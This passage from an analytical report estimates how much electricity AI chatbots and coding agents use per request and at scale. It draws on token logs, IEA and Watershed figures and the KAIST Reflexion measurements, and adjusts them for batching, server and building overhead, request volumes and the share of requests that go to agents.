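Couch used one of those two methods in January 2026 to estimate that his median Claude Code session used 41 Wh. A session contains several requests, though people sometimes compare this figure with estimates for a single one. The median session had five messages from Couch, 24 model calls and 592,439 tokens, so it used about 8 Wh per message.

Couch's calculation, which he calls "napkin math", starts from an Epoch AI estimate that a ChatGPT query with about 100,000 input tokens uses 40 Wh. He divided this between input and output by assuming that an output token uses five times as much energy as an input token, the same ratio as Anthropic's prices. This gave 390 Wh per million input tokens, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and 39 Wh per million cache reads. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token input would have roughly halved these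 figures and put the session at 21 Wh.

Even so, Couch and Hausfather nearly agree on the energy per token, with 69 Wh per million tokens for Couch's session and 53 Wh for Hausfather's eight weeks. The difference between 8 Wh and 150 Wh per message comes from the amount of text. Each of Hausfather's prompts set off 2.5 times as many calls, and each call processed nine times as many tokens. Some of his work involved large data analyses, with several agents running at once.

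Energy per token does explain one outlier. Hausfather cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives 459 Wh for an agent session of 100,000 tokens. That is about 4,600 Wh per million tokens, more than 60 times Couch's rate. This may be because the calculator counts the text in a session once, while the logs count it again every time the model rereads it. Whatever the reason, Masley's rate is unsuitable for use with token counts from Claude Code.

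Hausfather quotes Watershed's range of 50 to 500 Wh for an agent request that makes 5 to 50 calls to a leading model, which is 10 Wh per call at both ends. Watershed calculated its agent figures rather than measuring them. It started from a chatbot baseline and applied a multiplier from AI Energy Score, a public benchmark on which reasoning models used about 30 times as much energy as ordinary ones. Multiplying a third of a watt-hour for a chat reply by 30 gives the 10 Wh per call.

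The IEA estimates that an agent making four to six calls uses 1.14 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with reasoning. The second figure is again about 10 Wh per call. This doesn't independently confirm Watershed's range, because the IEA also scaled up results from AI Energy Score, in this case for a model with 70 billion parameters. The IEA says its agent figures indicate only an order of magnitude.

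The choice between the two IEA figures matters more than almost any other assumption in this section. A plain text reply from the same model used 0.05 Wh, while the agent used 23 times as much without reasoning and 1,000 times as much with it. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that tasks such as reasoning, agents and video can use "hundreds or thousands of times more energy" than simple text. Of the two agent figures, only the one with reasoning is that high. *Powering the Digital Economy*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), likewise shows agents on a scale that runs to 60 Wh, where a bar for the 1.14 Wh figure without reasoning would hardly be visible.

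Both IEA figures count only the GPUs, so they are too low for a whole data center. But AI Energy Score runs one query at a time, and Watershed warns that this overstates the energy of a busy service.

| Estimate | Energy | Model calls | Energy per call | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, one message in the median session | 8 Wh | 5 | 1.7 Wh | 69 Wh |
| Hausfather, average prompt | 150 Wh | 12 | 12 Wh | 53 Wh |
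| Watershed, agent request | 50–500 Wh | 5–50 | 10 Wh | not given |
| IEA, agent without reasoning | 1.14 Wh | 4–6 | 0.2–0.3 Wh | not given |
| IEA, agent with reasoning | 50 Wh | 4–6 | 8–13 Wh | not given |

Hausfather, Watershed and the IEA all arrive at around 10 Wh per call, but for different reasons. Hausfather's calls use that much mainly because they reprocess a lot of text, while the benchmark's reasoning models do because they generate a lot of it. An agent that did both would use more energy per call.

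The task is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. When the same model repeated the same problem, its largest run typically used twice as many tokens as its smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Of the problems they expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

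Energy use also depends on the model. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. At 53 to 69 Wh per million tokens, that adds 80 to 100 Wh per problem, assuming the models use similar energy per token. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy, which tended to peak at moderate token use. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

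The software that runs the model also affects the figure. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of an engineer's token use, cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs using the same model. It also cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information. Cutting tokens from one step doesn't necessarily save energy over the whole request.

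Long software projects use the most energy. *LoLBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on large software systems, recorded an average of 1.6 million tokens of uncached input and 145,800 tokens of output per attempt. That comes to about 910 Wh at Couch's rates, or about 460 Wh at the lower rates for shorter inputs. Cache reads would add to both figures.

### Low, middle and high values

A calculation about millions or billions of requests should use the mean energy per request across everything people ask agents to do. Nobody has measured this mean, but the evidence supports three values, with different degrees of confidence.

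A low value is 8 Wh, from Couch's median session. It suits a service where most requests are short, with about five calls and 25,000 tokens in each. It is probably low even for Couch's work, because it comes from a median. He estimates he uses 1,300 Wh on a median day, which would take 32 median sessions, so longer sessions probably account for much of his total. An agent that runs a smaller model without reasoning could use less, as the IEA's 1.14 Wh suggests, but it would be less capable.

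For the middle figure, 50 Wh is a reasonable choice, though it has the weakest evidence behind it. At the energy per token from the two sets of logs, it corresponds to a request of about 700,000 to 950,000 tokens, which is six to eight times as many as in one of Couch's messages and a quarter to a third as many as in one of Hausfather's prompts. It also matches the IEA's figure for an agent with reasoning and the bottom of Watershed's range, but these add only a little support because both depend on the same benchmark.

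The high value is 150 Wh, Hausfather's average over more than a thousand real prompts. It already represents data center electricity, so adding the building's overhead would count that overhead twice. Using it for everyone assumes that the average person gives an agent as much work as Hausfather does, but he places himself "pretty far down the tail" of users. If cache reads use 25% as much energy as new input, the same prompts would average 290 Wh. Single tasks can use much more, as the *LoLBench* attempts do, but the average across all requests would reach several hundred watt-hours only if people normally used agents for long software projects.

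## Adjusting a test measurement to a working data center

A laboratory figure usually needs two corrections before it describes a commercial service. Batching lowers it, while including the power used by the rest of the server, the cooling and the spare machines raises it.

The KAIST estimate needs both adjustments. Reflexion used 348.41 Wh over 12 minutes, an average of about 1.7 kW, which is the power drawn by eight chips reserved for one request. A commercial operator would also use those chips for many other people's requests during that time.

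### How much batching saves

Kim and colleagues also tested a server that handled many agent requests at once, but with a simpler setup than the one used for the 199 GW figure. They ran ReAct, which has no retries, on the 8B model and a single chip. Requests arrived at random intervals, and the team raised the rate until the slowest responses began to take much longer. Throughput on HotpotQA rose from 0.10 to 2.6 requests per second, a factor of about 25. On WebShop, the simulated shopping site, it rose from 0.19 to 1.2, a factor of 6.2. The average request took 2.1 times as long as on an otherwise idle machine.

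The team attributes the larger gain on HotpotQA to idle time. WebShop's shopping site ran locally and responded in as little as 20 milliseconds, far faster than Wikipedia did for HotpotQA. The chip therefore waited longer during HotpotQA runs, which left more time to process other users' calls. Idle time can't explain the whole difference, because the chip was never idle for more than 54.5% of a run. Filling that time would raise throughput at most 2.2 times, but the two gains differ by a factor of four. WebShop's longer inputs probably account for some of the rest.

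Both gains depend heavily on cache reads. With caching on, the busy server completed 5.62 times as many ReAct requests on average as with caching off. For ordinary chat, the increase was only 3%. When an agent has the machine to itself, caching shortens its requests by only about 16%. On a busy server, processing one user's long input delays everyone else's output, so skipping that work helps the whole batch. The gains of 25 and 6.2 already include caching, so multiplying them by 5.62 would count it twice.

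Higher throughput doesn't reduce energy per request by the same factor, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of a whole server while a coding agent worked through 50 software problems, one at a time. The server had two recent Nvidia GPUs and ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Together the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was running and about 150 watts while the agent waited for a tool. If GPUs like these are busy half the time, filling their idle time with other requests doubles their throughput but reduces their energy per request by only 16%.

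Most of the saving comes from generating text for several users at once. When Luo and colleagues gave a server one mathematics problem at a time, it generated 48 tokens per second and used about 30 joules per token. With 16 chat requests arriving every second, the same server generated 1,494 tokens per second and used 0.92 joules per token, a 32-fold reduction. It drew about 1.4 kW in both cases.

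A desktop computer can use less energy per token than a large server that has only one user. In the blog post *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates from Apple's measurements that a Mac Studio running the same model needs at most 15 joules per token. That is half as much as the server with a single problem, but 16 times as much as the busy server.

The coding agent used 58 joules of server energy per output token, 63 times as much as the busy chat server, which batched its requests. The mathematics problems, which had short inputs and no tools, used 32 times as much per token as batched chat. Batching alone could not eliminate the coding agent's remaining factor of two, which comes from its longer inputs and the time it spent waiting for tools. Each coding task took about 830 Wh at the server, more than five times Hausfather's average prompt, partly because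 the agent had the machine to itself.

### Where batching stops helping

Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Agents Live?*, explain why long inputs limit the saving. They fitted a formula to measurements on A100 and H100 chips, with a typical error of about 10%:

energy per call = input tokens × energy per input token + output tokens × energy per output token

Batching barely changes the energy per input token, because the chip already processes all the tokens of an input in parallel. Each output token takes energy to read the model's parameters, which is split across the batch, and energy to read the stored results for the request's text, which this formula counts in full for each request.

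The KAIST team's larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, shows how much this matters. Its parameters take up about 140 GB at two bytes each, and its stored results take up about 0.33 MB for every token of text. The chips therefore have to read the following amounts of data for each output token:

| Text in each request | One request at a time | 32 requests at once | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 141 GB | 5.7 GB | 25 times |
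| 150,000 tokens | 189 GB | 54 GB | 3.5 times |

The input length in the first row is close to that of the longest inputs on HotpotQA, and the length in the second is typical of a call from a coding agent such as Claude Code. Even the smaller reduction assumes that 32 long requests fit in memory. The eight chips in the KAIST test had 320 GB in total, enough for the model and only three requests of 150,000 tokens. A batch of three would halve the reading.

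Newer chips have more memory, and many newer models store less data per token. Oviedo and colleagues list better storage of this data among improvements already in use or close to it, and cite speedups of 2 to 15 times. Still, a coding agent may not gain as much from batching as a chatbot does.

Tools can also limit the gain from a larger batch. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) tested five agents, most of which ran their tools on the server's CPUs. Doubling the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128 raised a coding agent's throughput by only 15% to 18%, and a web-research agent's by at most 5%. The CPUs had more jobs than their cores could handle, which left the GPU waiting.

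Raj and colleagues point out that most tools in the KAIST tests called outside services such as Wikipedia, and these calls are easy to run in parallel. The objection is sound, although two of the paper's five authors work at Intel, which sells server processors. The 25-fold gain on HotpotQA is a favorable case, with short inputs and a tool that puts almost no load on the server.

### The rest of the server and the building

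During the coding tasks, the server that Luo and colleagues metered drew an average of 1,406 watts. The GPUs accounted for 785 watts, the central processors for 333 and the memory for 14. The remaining 274 watts went to fans, losses in power conversion and smaller parts. Converting a GPU-only reading to this server's total power would mean multiplying it by 1.8, and the multiplier was nearly the same for mathematics and chat. It would be lower for a server with less powerful central processors.

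The right multiplier also depends on the tools. Raj and colleagues measured how much of a machine's energy, above what it uses when idle, goes to the central processors. For a coding agent, the share was 10% to 16% with up to eight requests at once, but 33% with 128, because batching makes the GPUs more efficient but does much less for the tools. For an agent that searched a large collection of documents, the share was 61% at every batch size. In the HotpotQA test, the searches ran on Wikipedia's servers, and the KAIST figure leaves out that energy.

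The building adds its own overhead to the server's. Oviedo and colleagues use a PUE of 1.05 to 1.40 for large AI data centers. PUE covers only what the building adds, so multiplying a GPU-only figure by a PUE of 1.2 still leaves out the rest of the server, which uses more than 40% of the power.

At Colossus, the 150 MW total is 2.1 times the GPUs' 70 MW, a ratio that covers both kinds of overhead. The 70 MW works out to 700 watts per chip, the maximum rating of an H100, so the ratio probably compares rated power, not metered energy. But multiplying the server multiplier of 1.8 by a PUE of 1.2 also gives about 2.1, and Ostrovsky writes that less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips, which implies a ratio above 2.

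Google's multiplier is lower. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, divide the 0.24 Wh of a median Gemini prompt into four parts:

- 58% for the active AI chips
- 25% for the central processors and memory
- 10% for idle machines kept ready for surges and failures
- 8% for the building

The total, which includes idle machines, is 1.72 times the energy of the active chips. Google designs its own chips and runs unusually efficient buildings, so 1.72 is probably near the low end for the industry. If Google had counted only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centers, it would have reported 0.10 Wh, so the choice of what to include changes its result by a factor of 2.4.

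### Uneven demand, networking and spare machines

An operator needs enough servers for the busiest hour, and those servers use power during the quiet hours too. Oviedo and colleagues account for this with a fleet factor of 1.31 (1.08 × 1.10 × 1.10).

The factor of 1.08 accounts for uneven demand. The calculation assumes that the load on a server rises and falls smoothly between 50% and 100% over the day, with an average of 75%. The server draws 11.3 kW at full load and 2.7 kW when idle, so it would use 271.2 kWh a day at constant full load and 219.6 kWh with the varying load. That is 81% of the energy for 75% of the work, so each request takes 8% more energy than at full load.

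The first factor of 1.10 accounts for the network that connects the servers. In an Nvidia reference design, this is about 8% of the computing equipment's peak power, which the team rounds up to 10%. Sending text over outside networks adds very little. Fortuna and colleagues calculated that messages between agents in different places account for less than 0.25% of the task's total energy.

The second factor of 1.10 accounts for spare servers. The team supports it with a figure of 8% from Google, but in Google's breakdown 8% is the building's share, and idle machines take 10%. The correct figure of 10% fits the assumption slightly better.

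Garland and Heneghan use the same factor in their university simulation. They describe the terms for demand and spare servers as illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any company. They apply the factor once, only to energy that the server calculation and the PUE leave out. A service with sharp daily peaks, or one that promises very fast responses, would need a higher factor.

### The KAIST estimate after correction

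The energy saved by batching depends on how much more power a busy chip draws. Kim and colleagues don't report the power for their test of simultaneous requests. Reflexion averaged about 230 watts on the same model and chip, and the calculation below assumes that a fully loaded chip draws 400 watts, or 1.74 times as much. A 25-fold gain in throughput then divides the energy per request by about 14, and a 6.2-fold gain divides it by about 3.6. Multiplying by 2.1 accounts for the energy used by the rest of the server and the building.

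| | With the WebShop gain | With the HotpotQA gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in throughput | 6.2 times | 25 times |
| Reduction in chip energy | 3.6 times | 14 times |
| Chip energy per request | 98 Wh | 24 Wh |
| Data center energy per request | 209 Wh | 52 Wh |
| Average power at 71.4 million requests a day | 0.6 GW | 0.15 GW |
| Average power at 13.7 billion requests a day | 120 GW | 30 GW |

The 199 GW becomes roughly 30 to 120 GW, and the 1 GW becomes 0.15 to 0.6 GW, so batching outweighs the missing overhead even with the smaller gain. An allowance for uneven demand and spare servers would raise both ends of the range by about a fifth. (The network is already part of the Colossus total.)

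This calculation applies a result for ReAct on a small model to Reflexion on a large one. Reflexion runs the same kind of loop of successive calls, so a busy server could fill the gaps with other requests in much the same way. Memory shouldn't be an obstacle, because after loading the model, the eight chips have room for about three times as much stored text as the single chip has with the 8B model. But the eight chips have to exchange data for every token, and Reflexion adds its own criticisms to the input, so the gain could be smaller.

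Waiting time is a bigger problem. If Reflexion slowed down as much as ReAct did, a 12-minute request would take 25 minutes. To give faster answers, an operator would have to run smaller batches, which use more energy per request.

The corrected range could be too high, because the assumption of 400 watts is cautious. The GPUs that Luo and colleagues tested drew about as much power writing for one user as for many. If the chips in the KAIST test also drew no more power when busy, the range would be 17 to 69 GW.

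The KAIST test also used chips from 2020, on which a chat reply from the 70B model took 2.55 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.09 Wh, 28 times less, for the same model on a busy server with newer chips and lower numerical precision, including the building's own power use. If Reflexion benefited equally, running it at search-scale volume would take about 7 GW. Agents have longer inputs than chats, so they would probably gain less, but the total could still be below 30 GW.

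The corrected energy of 52 to 209 Wh per request covers nearly the same range as the previous section's middle and high values of 50 and 150 Wh. This is partly a coincidence, because those values are for modern agents doing varied and often larger tasks, while the KAIST figure is for an inefficient agent running on old chips and answering factual questions.

### From average power to capacity

These results are all averages, but an operator has to build for the busiest hour. Oviedo and colleagues assume a daily pattern in which the busiest hour brings 1.33 times the average number of requests. Power varies less, because even an idle server draws 2.7 kW. A server averages 9.15 kW over the day and peaks at 11.3 kW, or 1.24 times the average.

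The simplest way to estimate capacity is to divide average power by a utilization rate, the share of its capacity that a site uses on average. Uptime Institute puts this rate at 50% to 80% for the largest sites. In the pattern above, average power is 81% of peak power, so dividing by 80% gives a capacity barely above the daily peak, while dividing by 50% gives about 1.6 times the peak.

For the corrected KAIST range, this gives:

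| Average power | Capacity at 80% utilization | Capacity at 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 GW | 0.19 GW | 0.3 GW |
| 0.6 GW | 0.75 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 30 GW | 38 GW | 60 GW |
| 120 GW | 150 GW | 240 GW |

The utilization rate already accounts for the daily peak, so multiplying by 1.24 as well would count the peak twice. The fleet factor corrects for a different effect of uneven demand. It adds the energy that underused servers waste, while the utilization rate adds capacity that is unused for part of the day.

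Chat needs far less power. The Microsoft estimate of 0.73 GWh a day for a billion queries equals an average draw of 30 MW, which requires 38 MW of capacity at 80% utilization.

Agents could make the peak sharper or flatter. If people mostly use them during office hours in one region, the peak will be well above 1.24 times the average. But many agents work while nobody is waiting, and operators could run those at night. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest moving agent work that isn't urgent to machines with cheaper or cleaner electricity.

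### Which corrections a figure still needs

Published figures include different parts of the total, so applying every correction to every figure would count some parts twice. In the table, "Add" marks a part that the figure leaves out.

| Figure | Batching | Rest of the server | Building (PUE) | Fleet factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, energy per request | Add | Add | Add | Add |
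| IEA, energy per agent request | Add | Add | Add | Add |
| Luo and colleagues, coding agent | Add | Included | Add | Add |
| Oviedo and colleagues, energy per query | Included | Included | Included | Add |
| Oviedo and colleagues, daily total | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Garland and Heneghan, simulated energy use | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini prompt | Included | Included | Included | Included |

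The last row has a small exception for the data center's network, which Elsworth and colleagues leave out because they expect its share to be negligible for a text prompt. Including it requires adding only the network's part of the fleet factor, since Google's figure already covers idle machines.

The table omits Altman's 0.34 Wh because it is unknown what that figure covers, and Hausfather's 150 Wh because it needs no further adjustment for overhead. Hausfather's figure accounts for batching correctly only if the energy per token he took from Watershed does, and that cannot be checked against his logs.

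The IEA's figure of 50 Wh for an agent with reasoning is more likely too high than too low for the short requests it describes, because batching would probably lower it by more than the overhead would raise it. The main support for using 50 Wh as a middle value for agents in general is therefore the token logs, in which many real requests are much longer.

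## Choosing the number of requests per day

KAIST's lower figure of 71.4 million requests a day is based on a count of people, and its higher figure of 13.7 billion is based on a count of web searches. Neither is a count of agent requests. ChatGPT's actual traffic is between the two figures, and only a small part of it goes to agents.

### Where 71.4 million comes from

Kim and colleagues started from estimates that ChatGPT had between 500 million and 1.27 billion weekly users in 2025. They divided by seven to get 71.4 to 181.4 million daily users, then used the low end and assumed one agent request per person a day.

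Dividing by seven gives the lowest number of daily users that is mathematically possible. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent a message in the past seven days, so a person who uses ChatGPT every day counts once, like a person who used it on a single day. The correct conversion is:

average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

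The 500 million weekly users amount to 71.4 million daily users only if everyone uses ChatGPT on exactly one day a week. If people use it on three days a week on average, there are 214 million daily users.

People almost certainly use ChatGPT on more than one day a week. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research by OpenAI and two universities, reports about 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or about 25 messages per user per week. If people used ChatGPT only one day a week, they would have to send an average of 25 messages that day.

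The assumption of one agent request per person, on the other hand, is too high. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that in June 2026, a year after the KAIST paper first appeared, fewer than 1% of individual users had tried Codex, OpenAI's main agent, in the previous four weeks. So although 71.4 million is too low for ChatGPT's daily users, it was far too high for the number of people who gave an agent work every day. Because these errors partly cancel out, the figure is more useful as an estimate of agent requests than its derivation suggests.

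### How many prompts ChatGPT receives

OpenAI gave the figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day to the news site Axios in July 2025. About 330 million of the prompts came from the United States (Silberling, 2025, *ChatGPT users send 2.5 billion prompts a day*). KAIST's 71.4 million requests equal about 3% of that traffic.

The count is now well over a year old, and traffic was growing quickly when OpenAI released it. Weekly message volume rose more than 500% in the year to July 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*. Feedough's *OpenAI statistics* gives 3 billion messages a day across all of OpenAI's products for August 2025, but Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists 2.5 billion as the latest official daily figure. OpenAI's usage data, updated in October 2026, breaks messages down by topic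 and type of user but does not include a total.

User counts are more recent. At the end of July, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company's models reached more than a billion active users. According to CTV News, this count covers ChatGPT and two OpenAI agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work. By November 2, ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI product lead quoted by Sacra, a company that researches private businesses.

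In mid-2025, 700 million weekly users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 3.6 each. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send roughly 4.3 billion a day. Replacing the 2.5 billion with Feedough's figure of 3 billion raises the estimate to 5.1 billion.

The number of messages each user sends per day may have changed. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than when they started, which would push the total up. But ChatGPT has added hundreds of millions of newer users, who may send fewer. An estimate of 4.3 billion requests per day is good enough for this calculation, because the share of requests that go to agents is much less certain.

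### Where 13.7 billion comes from

Kim and colleagues took the number of Google searches per day from DemandSage, a statistics website. Google publishes no daily figure, and DemandSage's almost certainly comes from a yearly one that Google gave in a March 2025 blog post, Srinivasan's *AI, personalization and the future of shopping*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) quotes the sentence, "We already see more than 5 trillion searches on Google annually," and says it is based on internal Google data from January 2025. Five trillion searches a year is 13.7 billion a day.

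The figure of 13.7 billion searches a day is less precise than the decimal suggests. Google said "more than" 5 trillion a year, so 13.7 billion is a minimum. Silberling reports that Neil Patel, a marketing consultant, also estimates 13.7 billion, but he may well have done the same division. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* mentions a higher estimate of 5.9 trillion a year, or 16.2 billion a day.

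A lower figure of about 10 billion searches a day would mean 3.65 trillion a year, well below Google's minimum. For years the best available figure was at least 2 trillion searches a year, or 5.5 billion a day, which Google confirmed in 2016.

The number has hardly changed for 2026. Daily Tribune's *Google powers up in scam war* (March 2026) reports about five trillion searches a year, with the volume still growing. It also quotes Dan Taylor, a Google vice president, as saying that people are moving from short keywords to longer, conversational queries. Those are closer to what people ask a chatbot, so comparing search with AI is becoming a little more natural.

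### Searches, prompts, requests and model calls

Using search volume to estimate agent requests assumes that each search would become one request. Many searches don't need an agent, such as when someone types the name of a website to get to it. In other cases, one agent request would replace several searches. For example, a person who wants to know which of two film directors was born first might search for each of them, while an agent would need only one request. If an agent request replaced three searches on average, 13.7 billion searches would become 4.6 billion requests.

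The agent might then run several searches. If a search engine's total includes those searches, adding that total to the number of agent requests would count the same work twice.

Mixing up user requests and model calls causes larger errors. Hausfather's prompts to Claude Code used about 150 Wh each and set off 12 model calls on average. For a thousand such prompts:

- 1,000 requests × 150 Wh = 150 kWh, which is correct.
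- 12,000 model calls × 150 Wh = 1,800 kWh, which is 12 times too high.
- 1,000 requests × 12 Wh per call = 12 kWh, which is about 12 times too low.

The mistake is easy to make because "query" can mean either unit. A company that reports how many calls its servers process is counting queries as Oviedo and colleagues do, so multiplying that number by KAIST's energy per query would repeat the error in the second line.

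### What share of requests goes to agents

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's data on its own products. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. Individual users are those on free or paid personal plans, and organizational users are those on business plans.

| Group | Users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex share of output tokens |
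|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives nearly the same token share, 64%, for the company's enterprise customers. The 99.8% share in Friar's post covers only OpenAI's own staff, although the post's phrase "across OpenAI" could be read to include customers.

The share of requests falls between the two columns. It is higher than the share of users, because people who use Codex tend to use it a lot, and lower than the share of tokens, because an agent writes much more per request than a chatbot does. Among engineers at client companies, Codex wrote 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens but 88.3% of the group's total, because the heaviest AI users were the ones who had adopted Codex.

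A token share can be converted to a request share with an estimate of how much more an agent writes. If agents write a share T of all output tokens, and an agent request produces k times as many as a chat reply, then:

agent share of requests = T ÷ (T + k × (1 − T))

Hausfather's prompts produced roughly 11,000 output tokens each. The average chat reply in the Microsoft model has 433, so k is about 25. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher k.

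| Output of an agent request, compared with a chat reply | Agent share, individual users | Agent share, organizational users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| 25 times | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| 50 times | 0.4% | 3.3% |

The top row may be closer to the truth than the bottom one, because Hausfather gives his agent unusually large jobs and chat replies are longer than 433 tokens when a model reasons before answering. Both factors would make the real ratio smaller and the agent share larger.

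The number of Codex users provides a separate check. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June. Hausfather sent his agent an average of about 20 prompts a day over eight weeks. If every Codex user did the same, Codex would receive 100 million requests a day, or about 3% of ChatGPT's traffic at the time. The real number was probably well below that, because Johnston and colleagues found that the median user outside OpenAI ran Codex only occasionally. KAIST's 71.4 million was an unrealistic assumption about ChatGPT's users, but it is therefore a plausible order of magnitude for daily requests to Codex in 2026.

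These figures cover only one company. Requests to Claude Code and other competing agents would add to the total, as would agents that run automatically inside other companies' software.

The share is also rising quickly. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Since February, the number at enterprise customers had grown fivefold among engineers, 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal departments, though legal departments started with almost none. Even in June, Codex accounted for only 1.9% of the average legal worker's output tokens.

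The boundary between chatbots and agents isn't sharp. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of messages to ChatGPT led to the use of at least one tool, such as web search, while about 40% of messages to Codex led to no tool use. If any system that uses a tool counts as an agent, about a fifth of ChatGPT's messages already go to one. But a chatbot that looks up one fact before it answers does far less work than a coding agent, so an estimate that uses this broad definition should assume less energy per request.

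The count should include all messages to an agent, even Codex messages without tools, because Hausfather's 150 Wh is an average over everything he typed, including short follow-ups. Counting only large tasks would require a higher energy figure per request.

### Combining chat and agents

Once the agent share is known, the mean energy per request is a weighted average:

mean energy = (1 − agent share) × chat energy + agent share × agent energy

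The Microsoft estimate implies a mean of 0.56 Wh per chat request. If an agent request uses 150 Wh and agents make up 1% of requests, the mean across all requests is 0.99 × 0.56 + 0.01 × 150, or about 2.1 Wh. If agents make up 10%, it is 15.5 Wh. The table compares these results with those for the low and middle energy values for agents.

| Agent share | Agents at 8 Wh | Agents at 50 Wh | Agents at 150 Wh |
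|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 Wh | 0.56 Wh | 0.56 Wh |
| 1% | 0.63 Wh | 1.1 Wh | 2.1 Wh |
| 3% | 0.78 Wh | 2.0 Wh | 5.0 Wh |
| 10% | 1.3 Wh | 5.5 Wh | 15.5 Wh |
| 100% | 8 Wh | 50 Wh | 150 Wh |

At 150 Wh per request, agents use as much energy as all chat combined when they handle one request in 270. They account for almost three-quarters of total energy use when they handle 1% of requests, and 97% when they handle 10%. From 10% on, chat hardly affects the total, and doubling the agents' share of requests nearly doubles it.

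Higher energy per agent request can also offset a lower agent share. A 3% share at 50 Wh gives almost the same mean as a 1% share at 150 Wh. Someone who knows only a service's total energy use therefore can't tell whether a few people are giving agents large jobs or many people are giving them small ones.

The formula needs a share of requests, and using a share of tokens instead seriously overestimates the mean energy per request. For individual users, Codex accounts for 16.5% of output tokens, which corresponds to 0.8% of requests. The token share would give a mean of 25 Wh, while the request share gives 1.8 Wh.

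By contrast, using the loose definition of an agent changes the mean energy per message little if the energy figure matches that definition. If the 21.9% of ChatGPT messages that involve tools use 1.14 Wh each, the IEA's figure for an agent without reasoning, the mean rises from 0.56 to 0.69 Wh.

### A current volume and a search-scale volume

For current use, a reasonable choice is 4.3 billion requests a day with an agent share of 2%, or 86 million agent requests a day. The 2% share is higher than the central estimate of 0.8% for individual users because organizations use agents much more and Codex was still growing fast in June. These figures describe a service the size of ChatGPT, not the whole industry.

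At search-scale volume, 13.7 billion requests a day, an agent share of 10% gives 1.37 billion agent requests a day, 16 times as many. The 10% is an assumption, but it falls within the 3% to 15% estimated above for organizations today. In this scenario, people everywhere use AI as often as they now use Google, and agents handle about the same share of their requests as they did for employees with business accounts in mid-2026.

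| Volume | Requests per day | Agent share | Agent requests per day | Mean energy, with agents at 150 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.3 billion | 2% | 86 million | 3.5 Wh |
| Search-scale | 13.7 billion | 10% | 1.37 billion | 15.5 Wh |
| Search-scale, as KAIST assumes | 13.7 billion | 100% | 13.7 billion | 150 Wh |

The last row is an upper limit for this volume. People would reach it only if they used an agent, at several hundred times the energy, even for questions that a chatbot could answer in a single call.

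## Running the calculation and testing whether the result is possible

Multiplying each of five energy figures by each of three request volumes gives fifteen results, from 1.7 MW to 199 GW. The arithmetic is correct in every case. We narrow the range by using evidence about the inputs and by checking whether enough chips, money and electricity exist for the largest results.

### Average power for each combination

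| Energy per request | 71.4 million requests a day | 2.5 billion requests a day | 13.7 billion requests a day | Corrections still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 Wh, mean chat query | 1.7 MW | 58 MW | 0.32 GW | Fleet factor |
| 3.91 Wh, median long query | 12 MW | 0.41 GW | 2.2 GW | Fleet factor, and a mean in place of the median |
| 41 Wh, median coding session | 122 MW | 4.3 GW | 23 GW | Division by five, for a single message |
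| 150 Wh, average prompt to a coding agent | 446 MW | 16 GW | 86 GW | None |
| 348 Wh, Reflexion on the 70B model | 1.0 GW | 36 GW | 199 GW | Batching, rest of the server, PUE and fleet factor |

The fleet factor of 1.31 raises the first row to 0.42 GW at search-scale volume and the second to 2.9 GW. Replacing the median in the second row with the mean has a larger effect. The Microsoft results imply a mean of about 8 Wh for long queries, which gives 4.6 GW, or 6 GW with the fleet factor.

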